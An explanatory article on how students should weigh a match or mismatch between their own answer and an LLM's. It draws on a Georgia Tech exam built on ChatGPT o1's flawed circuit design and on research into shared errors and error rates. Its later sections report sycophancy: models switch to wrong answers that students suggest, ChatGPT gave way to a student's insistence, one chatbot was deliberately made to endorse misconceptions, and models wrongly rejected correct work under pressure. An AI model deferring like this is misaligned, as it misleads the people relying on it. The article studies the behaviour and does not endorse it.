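# When a student's own answer meets a wrong LLM answer: recognising the error and deciding what to do

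## What happened when a student and ChatGPT reached the same wrong answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a system such as ChatGPT that produces text, including worked solutions, in reply to a request. Students often ask an LLM for a solution, but they also use one to check a solution they have already worked out. If the LLM is wrong and its answer differs from the student's, the student has to decide which to believe. If both have made the same mistake, the answers match, and the student has no reason from the comparison to look again.

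Many teenagers use AI to check their own answers. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a US survey of 1,017 people aged 13 to 17, 70% used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 43% said they used it to check whether an answer was correct after completing an assignment, which is about 30% of the whole age group. NORC at the University of Chicago collected the responses between 30 April and 14 May 2026 and weighted them to match the US population of that age. Common Sense Media treats whether AI tools can reliably check student work as an open question.

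Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe using ChatGPT's wrong solutions as exam material in a first course on electric power systems at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in spring 2025. Mostly final-year undergraduates and new graduate students take the course. They gave a circuit design problem to o1, a version of ChatGPT, and the 30 students in the class had to find every error in its solution, explain the physical principle behind each one, and supply a correct solution. One student mentioned first solving the problem without looking at ChatGPT's output, getting the same wrong answer, and then "being unsure how to proceed".

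Talkington and Molzahn describe the episode only in that one sentence. They do not report what the student did next, whether the student found the mistake, or what mark the student received. They also withheld details of students' methods to protect privacy.

Unlike a student checking homework, this student knew that ChatGPT's solution contained errors, because the task was to find them. The match, which would have seemed reassuring on an ordinary assignment, was therefore a sign that the student's own answer was probably wrong too. But it didn't show where the mistake was. The student had already worked through the problem and found the flawed design acceptable, and ChatGPT's solution presented much the same design with a fluent justification.

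### The circuit problem

The mistake is easier to understand than the subject suggests. Mains electricity is alternating current, and the power that flows in an alternating-current circuit has two parts. Active power does work, such as heating a room or turning a motor, and engineers measure it in watts (W). Reactive power moves back and forth between the source and the equipment without doing any work. Its unit is the volt-ampere reactive (VAr). Reactive power still takes up capacity in the wires, so a customer who draws a lot of it may pay more. The usual measure of how well a circuit avoids it is the power factor. With active power P and reactive power Q, the formula is

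power factor = P / √(P² + Q²)

A power factor of 1 means the source handles no reactive power. An engineer can bring the power factor closer to 1 by adding components that offset the equipment's reactive power, such as inductors, which consume reactive power, or capacitors, which supply it.

In the exam problem, the equipment, or load, draws a constant 50 W of active power. Its reactive demand varies continuously from −36 VAr (supplying) to 60 VAr (consuming). The designer may add one permanently connected inductor and one capacitor that a switch connects or disconnects, choosing the size of both and the level of demand at which the switch operates. The payment to the utility company depends on the lowest power factor anywhere in the demand range, so the aim is to minimise the largest amount of leftover reactive power.

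Write D for the load's reactive demand, L for the reactive power that the inductor consumes and C for the reactive power that the capacitor supplies. The source then has to handle

- D + L with the switch open (inductor only)
- D + L − C with the switch closed (inductor and capacitor)

Each switch setting leaves nothing over at only one level of demand: D = −L when the switch is open and D = C − L when it is closed. The choice of the two components sets these two cancellation points. At any other demand, the leftover equals the distance to the current setting's cancellation point, and a sensible switching rule always picks the setting whose point is nearer.

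ChatGPT o1 put the cancellation points at the two ends of the range. It set L = 36 to cancel −36 VAr with the inductor alone, and C = 60 + 36 = 96 to cancel 60 VAr with the inductor still in the circuit. The switch then operates at D = 12, halfway between the ends, where the uncancelled reactive power reaches 48 VAr and the power factor falls to 50/√(50² + 48²), or about 0.72.

The best design moves both cancellation points inward, to a quarter and three quarters of the way along the 96 VAr range, at −12 and 36. That requires L = 12 and C = 48. The switch still operates at 12, but the leftover never exceeds 24 VAr, and the power factor never falls below 50/√(50² + 24²), or about 0.90.

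| Load's reactive demand (VAr) | Leftover in ChatGPT's design (VAr) | Leftover in the best design (VAr) |
|---|---|---|
| −36 | 0 | 24 |
| −12 | 24 | 0 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 |
| 36 | 24 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 24 |
| Lowest power factor | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The same problem arises when placing two fire stations on a straight road 96 kilometres long so that no house is too far from one. Stations at the two ends leave the middle of the road 48 kilometres from help, while stations at the quarter points leave nobody more than 24 kilometres away. Talkington and Molzahn similarly point out that ChatGPT's circuit would still give a power factor near 1 at −37 or 61 VAr, but these values are just outside the load's range, so half of what each cancellation point can cover is wasted.

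The answer is fairly obvious when the question is about fire stations, but much less so in the circuit, for reasons that apply to a person as well as to a model. The goal is to limit the worst leftover after correction, which in ChatGPT's design occurs at a mild demand of 12 VAr. But the largest demands before correction are at the ends of the range, so the ends look like the places to fix. Cancelling there also replaces an awkward optimisation problem with two short equations, each with one unknown. The most natural check, putting −36 or 60 back into the equations, gives zero as intended, and ChatGPT's solution listed both "perfect" cancellations among its final results.

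Talkington and Molzahn call the approach "somewhat reasonable but fundamentally incorrect". They say ChatGPT had the right intuition, to shift the range with the inductor and then correct with the capacitor, and that its calculations were mostly sound. A student who retraced the derivation of the two component values would find no arithmetic error. The error was in an earlier decision, which ChatGPT introduced as "a common approach", and the student would have had to try other cancellation points to expose it.

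ChatGPT's solution contained two further errors, both in its commentary on the design. It said the leftover reactive power could reach 60 or 96 VAr at the extremes, but its own switching rule keeps it at or below 48 VAr. It also claimed that nobody could do better with a single fixed capacitor and a single fixed inductor. Talkington and Molzahn call that claim meaningless because the capacitor in this circuit is switched, not fixed. A student who had independently arrived at ChatGPT's design could still have caught both errors by reading closely, since the wrong leftover figure conflicts with another line of the solution, which correctly gives 48 VAr at the switching point, and the claim about fixed components doesn't match the circuit. The student would have been less likely to catch the mistaken choice of cancellation points, because their own work agreed with it.

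### How the class did

Of the 30 students, 11 found all three errors, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. Eight students supplied a fully correct solution. Another 7 had the correct component values and power factors but not the corresponding demand ranges. Three corrected only the ranges, 10 gave partial corrections of varying quality, and 2 corrected nothing.

Two statements in the paper do not match these counts. Talkington and Molzahn report that 66.33% of students missed at least one error, but 19 of 30 is 63.3%. They also conclude that more students failed to find any error than solved the whole problem correctly, but their tables show 7 students who found no errors and 8 who solved the whole problem. A difference of one student would be weak evidence in either direction.

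The data don't show whether the 7 students who found no errors had made ChatGPT's mistake themselves, because Talkington and Molzahn did not record how many students solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, or what answers those students got. Some of the 7 may have had no answer of their own and found the text convincing. Others may have noticed something odd but been unable to explain it well enough to earn the mark. The students who found no errors and the students who failed at the corrections were also partly different people, which suggests that finding an error and correcting it require somewhat different skills.

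*A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein, 2026) cites earlier research by Griston and Wilcox, from the same physics department at the University of Colorado Boulder, on courses where students review their own homework against the instructor's solutions. Those students struggled to identify where they had gone wrong even with a full and correct solution in front of them. The Georgia Tech student had a harder task, with only a wrong solution for comparison.

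Talkington and Molzahn had tried a similar exercise in the fall of 2023 with GPT-4, an earlier model. That class found errors much more reliably, with 21 of 28 students finding all or nearly all of them. The GPT-4 solution had eleven marked errors, many of them obvious to anyone who knew the material. It treated a load's power factor as unspecified when it could be calculated from the information in the problem. It wrongly combined two parallel capacitors by subtracting one reactance from the other. It also gave one reactance as 4,167 ohms when the correct magnitude was about 4.2 ohms.

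The 2023 and 2025 results are not a controlled comparison. The students were different, and so was the circuit, which in 2023 had two capacitors and three fixed periods of demand instead of a continuous range. The scoring differed too, since finding "all or nearly all" of eleven errors in 2023 was a looser standard than finding all three in 2025. If two of the three counts as nearly all, 16 of the 30 students in 2025 met the looser standard (53%), compared with 75% in 2023. The share of fully correct solutions differed less, at 10 of 28 students in 2023 (36%) and 8 of 30 in 2025 (27%). This is roughly the pattern one would expect if students understood the subject about as well in both years but the errors were harder to see in 2025, though the classes are too small to establish this.

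*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of LLM feedback on statistics exams, reports a similar contrast. Some faults were easy to recognise, as when the LLM refused to accept 30 cents in place of 0.30 euros, or mentioned birds and fishes in its feedback on a table about dogs and cats. Others were wrong explanations in convincing language, which the researchers feared would "silently" teach students incorrect concepts. GPT-4's subtraction of parallel reactances is easy to recognise as an error for anyone who has learned the rule. The o1 design is close to the convincing kind, since every line follows from the one before.

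OpenAI released the next reasoning model, o3, at the end of the spring 2025 semester, and Talkington and Molzahn tested it on all their problems. o3 was essentially correct on both power factor problems. For the 2025 circuit, it found the best design, L = 12 and C = 48. For the 2023 circuit, it wrote and ran a short program to search the possible component values, then compared the result with its own analysis. It still made many errors on another exam problem, which asked for the equations governing power flow in a small network.

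The mistake that caught the Georgia Tech student came from a model that OpenAI surpassed within months, and LLMs have improved a great deal since. When physics teachers at Colorado tried AI chatbots on their own course problems in spring 2026, the chatbots easily solved every one. The teachers were less satisfied with how the chatbots corrected real student work. Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein report that the quality of the corrections was uneven and depended heavily on the wording of the request, and that the feedback tended to address surface features and miss deeper conceptual problems. Because LLMs now give fewer wrong answers to standard problems, students have good reason to trust the next answer, even when it is wrong.

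### Copying or an independent mistake

If the student's account is accurate, the Georgia Tech student reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT without copying it, though a teacher who sees two matching wrong answers may well suspect copying. Talkington and Molzahn conclude from their experience with the course that the logical errors of recent LLMs may often resemble students' errors, so a teacher may struggle to tell whether a student copied a faulty solution or misunderstood the subject independently.

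They also argue that the resemblance suggests some deeper reason, because they wrote the exam problems themselves and no LLM can have had those problems, along with students' faulty solutions, in its training data. This rules out simple recall of an answer to this problem, but the model could still have picked up a habit from other worked solutions, in which matching the ends of a range may be a standard and often correct first step. Students could acquire the same habit from textbooks and worked examples.

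The paper has little evidence for the resemblance, only one student's remark and the impression of two instructors, who did not publish a count of the wrong answers students gave on their own. A larger comparison, *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), found a moderate correlation between the probabilities LLMs assign to answers and the wrong options students choose in multiple-choice questions.

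A shared wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying when fewer students would have given it unaided. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect students who copy whole assignments from an AI assistant, formalises this reasoning. A match on a correct answer proves nothing, because a well-prepared student gives the correct answer too. For a match on a wrong answer, the strength of the evidence for copying is the ratio p/q, where p is the probability that a copier submits that answer and q is the probability that a student working alone does.

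Suppose, for illustration, that a copier submits the LLM's wrong answer nine times in ten, and that a teacher initially believes 5% of the class copies. If 5% of honest students would make the same mistake, a match is 18 times as likely from a copier as from an honest student, and it raises the probability of copying from 5% to about 49%. If 45% of honest students would make it, the ratio is only 2, and the probability rises to about 10%. The matching answers look the same to the teacher in both cases. The cases differ only in q, the share of honest students who would make the mistake, and a teacher usually has no good estimate of it.

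Braun and colleagues get around this by choosing wrong answers at random, steering the AI assistants towards them, and looking for a pattern across 20 questions. They also ask the teacher for a cautious estimate of how often honest students would choose each wrong answer. A random wrong option seldom appeals to students, but an error that an LLM makes without steering could also appeal to them. Cancelling at the extremes may have a fairly high q because it appeals to people for several reasons. The Georgia Tech exam could not have measured q, because every student had access to ChatGPT's solution.

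Teachers do use shared errors as evidence. In *Editrail* (2026), a study of AI use in programming courses, one instructor reported that some students relied fully on generative AI for their homework and had "the same bug as ChatGPT's solution". That inference may have been sound, because a program can go wrong in many ways and an odd bug that few beginners would produce alone has a low q. The inference would be much weaker for a bug that beginners make every year.

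Instructors' concern about AI misuse makes such judgements harder. For *To Police or to Guide*, Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 computer science instructors at nine US institutions, who felt that AI misuse undermined their ability to evaluate students. Many had tried to make their assessments AI-proof, for instance with paper exams. They also described extra work policing students and worse relationships with them. A student who independently reaches the same wrong answer as an LLM may have little except rough notes to prove it. If the instructor is already looking for copying, that lack of proof is a reason to keep quiet about the match instead of asking about it.

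### Five ways the two answers can combine

The Georgia Tech episode is one of several situations that can arise when a person compares an answer with a machine's. Most of these situations have names that come from medicine. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), a doctoral thesis on how physicians use AI advice in diagnosis, adapts a two-by-two grid from work by Jussupow and colleagues. In its labels, "true" and "false" describe whether the AI is right, and "confirmation" and "conflict" describe whether it agrees with the person.

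Rosenbacke applies the labels mainly to errors. For example, a false conflict error occurs when a physician abandons a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one. For students, it is more useful to apply the labels to the situation before the student decides. A student in a false conflict may switch to the LLM's answer or keep their own, and only switching is an error.

The grid also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong and that there is only one way to be wrong. This is true of a yes-or-no diagnosis, where two wrong answers must be the same, but the circuit problem has any number of wrong designs, so it needs a fifth case in which both answers are wrong but different.

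| Case | Student's answer | LLM's answer | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | Right | Right | A match |
| False confirmation | Wrong | The same wrong answer | A match |
| True conflict | Wrong | Right | A difference |
| False conflict | Right | Wrong | A difference |
| Both wrong, with different answers | Wrong | A different wrong answer | A difference |

The circuit gives an example of each. If the student and the model both produce designs that cancel at −12 and 36, the result is a true confirmation. The Georgia Tech student, who had the same wrong answer as o1, got a false confirmation. If that student had consulted o3 a few months later, its correct design would have produced a true conflict. A classmate who had found the best design and then read o1's solution would have faced a false conflict.

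In the fifth case, a student might follow ChatGPT's plan but forget that the inductor stays in the circuit, and so choose a capacitor that supplies 60 VAr instead of 96. On finding the mistake, the student might well conclude that ChatGPT's different answer was right. But with the best switching rule, the student's design leaves at most 36 VAr, compared with 48 for ChatGPT's design and 24 for the best possible one, so correcting the mistake would make the design worse. A student who asks only which of two different answers is right overlooks the possibility that both are wrong.

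The student can observe only the last column of the table. If the two answers match, the student can't tell from the match whether it is a true or a false confirmation. If they differ and the problem has only one right answer, the student at least knows that one of them is wrong. *AI and XAI second opinion* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024, *Journal of Medical Ethics*) describes false confirmation errors as exceedingly difficult to detect. The article is about physicians, but a student with two matching answers lacks the same information.

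Real answers also don't always fit the five cases. Rosenbacke concedes that his grid has no category for "maybe", a common answer in medicine. Similarly, many of the Georgia Tech students were partly right. A student's final number can match the LLM's even though the reasoning differs, or the reasoning can match only up to a point.

In research on these situations, anchoring means that the first answer a person holds or sees influences their later judgement. A student who solves the circuit first may stay too close to that design when a better one appears, and one who reads ChatGPT's solution first may have trouble imagining cancellation points anywhere except at the ends.

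Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated student who feels 80% sure of each of 50 answers gets about 40 right. Calibration matters most when the student's answer differs from ChatGPT's, because a student who knows how reliable their work is on that type of problem has some basis for deciding whether to defend their answer.

Over-reliance means accepting an LLM's answer when it is wrong. It is easy to recognise in a false conflict, because the student visibly changes a right answer to a wrong one. In a false confirmation, the student hands in the wrong answer they already had, so an observer cannot tell whether the LLM's agreement stopped them from rechecking it or whether they would never have rechecked it anyway.

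## How much does a matching answer prove?

When a student's answer matches the LLM's, the chance that both are right depends on how often each is right on that kind of problem and how often they make the same mistake when both are wrong.

### The chance that a match is right

Let s be the chance that the student is right on a given kind of problem, and m the chance that the LLM is right. Let c be the chance that they give the same wrong answer if both are wrong. Suppose that the problem has only one right answer and that the LLM has not seen the student's work. Suppose also that, within this kind of problem, the student is as likely to be right when the LLM is right as when it is wrong.

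The answers can then match in two ways. Both are right with probability sm, and both are wrong in the same way with probability (1 − s)(1 − m)c. The chance that a matching answer is right is the first of these as a share of the total:

P(right | match) = sm / (sm + (1 − s)(1 − m)c)

If a student gets an ordinary kind of problem right 60% of the time and the LLM gets it right 95% of the time, with c = 0.42, a matching answer is right with probability 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.0084), or 98.5%. Most of that confidence comes from the LLM, which is right 95% of the time on its own.

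Some problems have a dominant misconception, a wrong idea so appealing that most wrong answers are the same. If the student is right 30% of the time on such a problem, the LLM is right 50% of the time, and c is 0.8, the probability that a matching answer is right is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.28), or only about 35%.

The table shows what would happen on average over 1,000 problems of each kind.

| Case | Ordinary problem | Problem with a dominant misconception |
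|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | 570 | 150 |
| False confirmation | 8 | 280 |
| True conflict | 380 | 350 |
| False conflict | 30 | 150 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 12 | 70 |
| Chance that a match is right | 98.5% | 35% |
| Chance that the student is right after a mismatch | 7% | 26% |

On ordinary problems, a student would get a false confirmation about once in every 120. The value of c hardly matters there, because the LLM is rarely wrong. Even if the student and the LLM always made the same mistake, a matching answer would still be correct 96.6% of the time.

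When the two answers differ on an ordinary problem, the student's is right only 7% of the time and the LLM's is right 90% of the time. In the remaining 3% of cases, both are wrong. In general, the student's answer is more likely to be right than the LLM's only if the student's success rate, s, is greater than the LLM's, m. A student who gets 90% of such problems right would still be right in only 31% of disagreements with an LLM that gets 95% right. Students who have particular reason to trust their work on one problem can use their confidence in that answer as s instead of their usual success rate, but only if that confidence is well calibrated.

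The assumption of independence is reasonable only within one kind of problem. Suppose four fifths of a course's problems are ordinary and one fifth have a dominant misconception, with the same numbers as above. A student who put the course averages into the formula (s = 0.54, m = 0.86, c = 0.50) would conclude that a matching answer is right 94% of the time. The true figure is 89%, because the student and the LLM tend to fail on the same problems. About nine in ten false confirmations come from the problems with a dominant misconception. A student who has matched the LLM many times without trouble may therefore have learned very little about how far to trust a match on those problems.

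### Agreement between peers

Philosophers have asked the same question about people. If two people who are about equally good at judging something find that they agree, should they each become more confident, or just keep the confidence they had? Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a family of rules for changing one's credence on learning someone else's. For a claim that is either true or false, the simplest version multiplies the two credences in the claim, p and q, and compares the result with the product of the two credences against it:

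new credence = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If one person is 60% sure and the other 70% sure, the new credence is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or 78%. This is higher than either person's starting credence, an effect Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. Averaging would give 65%, so the more confident person would become less sure after learning that someone agreed.

Their rule is the formula for a match with c = 1, which is the correct value for a yes-no question because it has only one wrong answer. On a question with many possible wrong answers, c is usually smaller and a match is stronger evidence, because two people who make unrelated mistakes will seldom arrive at the same wrong answer.

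A match makes the student's answer more likely to be right only if m is greater than c / (1 + c). On a yes-no question, this means that the LLM must be right more than half the time. In the example with the dominant misconception, the threshold is 0.44 and the LLM is right half the time, so a match raises the student's chance of being right only from 30% to 35%. In the Georgia Tech exam, the students knew that ChatGPT's solution was wrong, so m was effectively zero and a match was evidence against the student's answer.

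*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on Dietrich's result that, for opinions about objective chances, the multiplying rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. That is a good reason to become more confident if the evidence is separate. But if a student and an LLM have picked up the same habit from similar worked examples, a student who adds the LLM's opinion to their own counts some of the evidence twice. Using a larger c in the formula for a match corrects for this.

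### How often students and LLMs make the same mistake

A shared error is a mistake that students and LLMs both tend to make on the same problem. Shared errors are easiest to look for in multiple-choice questions, because people and models choose from the same fixed set of wrong options, called distractors.

The largest comparison, *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (February 2025), covers 3,202 questions in mathematics, biology, physics, social sciences, reading comprehension and the humanities. Each question had four options and answers from at least 50 students, who were right 60.5% of the time on average. The researchers tested ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

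When the models were wrong, they chose the students' most common distractor between 49% and 59% of the time. A random choice among three distractors would pick it 33% of the time. Larger models made far fewer errors, but their errors were at least as similar to the students'. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong and chose the students' most common distractor in 52% of those cases, while the largest got 435 wrong and chose it in 59%.

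These figures do not give c directly, because not every student who is wrong chooses the most common distractor. To get c, one has to multiply the model's share for each distractor by the students' share and add the results. When the largest Qwen model was wrong, it chose the students' most common distractor 59.3% of the time, the next most common 25.1%, and the least common 15.6%. Suppose, for illustration, that the students who miss a question split 55%, 25% and 20% over the same three options. Then

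c = 0.593 × 0.55 + 0.251 × 0.25 + 0.156 × 0.20 = 0.42

This value, used in the first example above, is not far above the 0.33 that a model choosing distractors at random would produce. A c of 0.8 requires wrong answers to be much more concentrated, with something like 90% of mistaken students and 88% of the model's wrong answers on the same option. Averages over thousands of questions can't show how many individual questions are like that.

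The shares also depended on the question format. Those above come from a test in which the model saw all four options and picked a letter, much as a student does. When the researchers instead measured how likely the model was to produce each answer's text without seeing the alternatives, the share for the distractor that students chose most often fell to between 39% and 44%. Students who ask an LLM an open question may therefore find fewer shared errors than those who paste in the options, although an open question also allows the student and the LLM to make errors that no test writer anticipated.

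That comparison used old models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 generations, and even the largest got about 14% of the questions wrong. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the same scale with current models, but a smaller one from 2026 suggests a different conclusion.

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used a 21-question test on relative motion that had not appeared online, so the models could not have memorised it. They submitted each question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento. The students averaged 62%, GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode switched off 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%.

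When these models got a question wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option repeatedly, while the students' errors were more spread out. But the model's wrong option was often not the one that students chose most. GPT-5.2 gave at least one wrong answer on 11 questions, and its most frequent wrong option matched the students' on 4 of them, all questions that it usually got right. On the 5 questions that it got right less than half the time, its most frequent wrong option always differed from the students'.

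One of those five shows why. A man on a bridge watches a boat pass along a river while a drone flies straight across to the other bank, and the question is whether the drone's speed is greater, equal or less for somebody on the boat. It is greater, because the boat's motion adds a component at right angles to the drone's own. About 84% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 chose "impossible to determine" in all 30 attempts. Its physics was correct, but it had misread the drawing and given the drone some motion along the river.

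A student is unlikely to misread the drawing in that way, so such errors will usually produce a visible mismatch and c will be low. On a question about orbital motion, though, GPT-5.2 read the picture correctly but reasoned badly, and it still favoured an option that students rarely chose. Tufino and colleagues conclude that the models' errors do not reproduce the students' common difficulties, although they cite an earlier study by Wheeler and Scherr in which ChatGPT's wrong answers often mirrored student misconceptions. A test of 21 questions, many with hand-drawn pictures, is too small and too particular to show which pattern is typical of current models.

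A student and a model seem most likely to share an error when both have seen one version of a problem much more often than another. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes an example from special relativity, in which early models consistently applied the standard Lorentz transformation, which converts measurements from one observer's frame to another's, when the problem required the inverse. The paper suggests that they did so because the standard form is far more common in physics texts. The example concerns only the models, though students read the same texts.

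*FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) gives little reason to rely on an LLM to warn students that a certain wrong answer is popular. It tested whether four open models could predict which wrong option students chose most often on school mathematics problems. The best model was right 47.9% of the time, against 35.8% for random guessing. A version of one model that reasoned at length before answering was right only 20.5% of the time. The test measured prediction, so it doesn't show which mistakes the models would make themselves.

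### How often LLMs are wrong, and whether asking again helps

A student also needs to know m, which varies a great deal with the model and with how the problem is presented. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) tested GPT-5.1 at Duke University before using some of its wrong answers in a survey of students. They gave the model screenshots of questions from two standard physics tests, asked each question 100 times in separate conversations, and accepted only single-letter answers. GPT-5.1 was right in 76% of attempts at 20 mechanics questions and 57% of attempts at 26 questions on electricity and magnetism.

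With s = 0.6 and c = 0.42 as before, a match would be right about 92% of the time in mechanics and 83% in electricity and magnetism. But these are averages, and the results vary widely between questions. GPT-5.1 answered 11 of the mechanics questions correctly in all 100 attempts and 3 others in 98. It got another 3 wrong every time, and on 2 of those it chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts. If a student also chose that option, m is zero and the match is certain to be a false confirmation.

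A student who distrusts a match might ask the LLM again in a new conversation. This can expose some errors, because GPT-5.1 was split between two or three options on several questions, and a second attempt would often give a different answer. It does not expose an error that the model makes consistently. If every attempt at a mechanics question were independent and had the model's average chance of being right, two attempts in a row would be wrong on about 6% of questions. But GPT-5.1 never got 3 of the questions right, and those alone make up 15% of the test. On one question in electricity and magnetism, it chose the same wrong option in 87% of attempts and never chose the right one.

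The test conditions probably caused part of the problem, because a model that may return only a letter has no room to write out its working. Tufino and colleagues found that switching on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode raised its average score from 73% to 85 or 86%. On a question about the surface of a liquid on a frictionless slope, its score rose from 7% to 90%. On the question about the drone and the boat, its score stayed close to zero at every setting because more reasoning did not correct the misread drawing.

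LLMs do much better on problems written out in full. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the questions, answer keys and grading of six physics benchmarks (sets of test problems for comparing models). The closest to ordinary coursework is UGPhysics, which consists of undergraduate problems. On its 82 text-only questions that passed the check, GPT-5.6-Sol was right 92% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91% and Claude Fable 5 88%. With the same s and c as before, an answer that matched a given one of these models would be right 96% to 98% of the time.

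Physicists examined 22 UGPhysics questions on which all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts had originally been marked wrong. The question or answer key was faulty in 18 cases, the grader had made a mistake in 3, and the model was actually wrong in only 1. So when a student's answer matches the LLM's but not the textbook's, the textbook may be wrong.

Two equivalent answers can also look different. In one problem, three balls held together by a rope support a fourth ball on top. For the tension in the rope, GPT-5.6-Sol gave P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the answer key gave √6P/18. Both equal about 0.136P, but the automatic grader gave no credit. A student comparing an answer with the LLM's could make the same mistake and start looking for an error that doesn't exist. Putting numbers into both expressions is a quick check.

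The choice of model still matters a lot for engineering problems with diagrams. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen LLMs on 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in many bridges. Each problem came with a drawing, and a typical task was to find the force in one bar and whether the load stretches or compresses it. Accuracy ranged from 64.5% for the weakest model to 97.0% for the strongest. With s = 0.6 and c = 0.42, a match would be right 87% of the time with the weakest model and 99% with the strongest. In an evaluation they cite from a few years earlier, GPT-4 correctly answered only 14% of the statics questions in a set for an engineering exam.

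Price and size are not a reliable guide to which model will be right. In the test on relative motion, Gemini 3 Pro did no better on any question than Gemini 3 Flash, which is smaller and faster. The remaining failures are also hard to predict from a question's subject. GPT-5.2 handled the physics of relative motion well, but it got one question wrong in 97% of attempts, while 87% of students got it right. The word "comoving" in the English translation, which has a special meaning in relativity, had led it to the wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time.

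### When the student has told the LLM the answer

These calculations assume that the LLM solved the problem without knowing the student's answer. But a student who wants to check an answer often includes it in the question. The LLM may then agree because of what the student wrote, a tendency known as sycophancy.

If the LLM always agreed with the student, a match would be no evidence that their answer was right. A student who is right 60% of the time would get a match on every problem, and a matching answer would still have a 60% chance of being right. Real LLMs fall between always agreeing and being unaffected by the student's answer. How much a match proves depends on how much more often they repeat a student's wrong answer once they have seen it.

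*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured this for five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each model answered every question without a hint and then again with several kinds of remark from an imaginary student. For example, the student might ask whether a particular option was the answer, or say that the answer was one of two options. Sometimes the student mentioned the right option and sometimes only wrong ones.

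The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 68% of the time when the student didn't mention an answer. Mentioning the right answer raised its accuracy by up to 14.7 percentage points, and mentioning a wrong one lowered it by up to 15. The larger models were less affected. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student mentioned on 18.8% of questions, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was more easily swayed than GPT-4o, although it came out nearly a year later.

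The effect on a single question could be large. On one question, with no hint, GPT-4.1-nano gave the right option a probability of 63.7% and a particular wrong option 20.7%. When the student asked about that wrong option, its probability rose to 98.9%.

Including the student's answer in the prompt can make matches more common but less reliable. Take a student who is right 60% of the time, and keep c at 0.42. If the student leaves their answer out of the prompt, they match GPT-4.1-nano on 46% of questions, and a match is right 88% of the time. Suppose instead that the student includes it, that the model's accuracy shifts by the largest amounts Arvin found, and that all the additional errors the model makes when the student is wrong repeat the student's answer. The two then match on 61% of questions, but a match is right only 81% of the time.

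Arvin's models answered with a single letter, which may have made them easier to sway than a model that works through the problem. A conversation also gives an LLM many more chances to agree. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew some machine learning but were not experts. The students had to fix two programs for training a model, each with four planted errors, and first wrote down what they thought was wrong. They used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers had instructed one to be sycophantic and support the students' mistaken ideas.

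With the less sycophantic chatbot, the students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated both about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% reported no difference between the chatbots.

The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast a student would meet in ordinary use. The researchers built one chatbot to be sycophantic. They also gave both chatbots notes on the student's misconceptions, written by another model that had seen the solutions, so the less sycophantic one had help that an ordinary chatbot lacks. Results also varied widely from student to student. But the finding that most students did not notice still affects how much a match proves, because students can discount agreement only if they suspect that their own words produced it.

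Students can also produce a match by insisting. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. In one session from October 2023, a student asked about the null hypothesis, the assumption of no difference that a statistical test tries to reject. ChatGPT gave the right answer, (b), several times, even after the student said it was (a). When the student told it to give (a) and submitted the question again, ChatGPT apologised and switched. It later returned to (b), but after another "thats wrong its A" it changed its final answer to (a), which was wrong.

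This student seems to have been testing ChatGPT as much as asking for help, since the same session contains a series of deliberately faulty R commands. About a hundred exchanges later, the student tried the same tactic on a misspelled file extension, and ChatGPT did not give way. But anyone who sincerely pressed a wrong answer would have had no sure way of knowing which kind of response they were getting. The two answers matched by the end of the exchange about the null hypothesis, but ChatGPT had received nothing new except the student's insistence.

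Newer models differ more in this respect than in their ability to solve problems. Apostolakis and colleagues gave their thirteen models correct solutions to the truss problems, along with a message from a student who was convinced the work was wrong. The student claimed that friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. On problems the models had solved correctly themselves, the best model wrongly rejected the student's work in 1.6% of cases and the worst in 50%. How well a model solved the problems only partly predicted how often it made this error.

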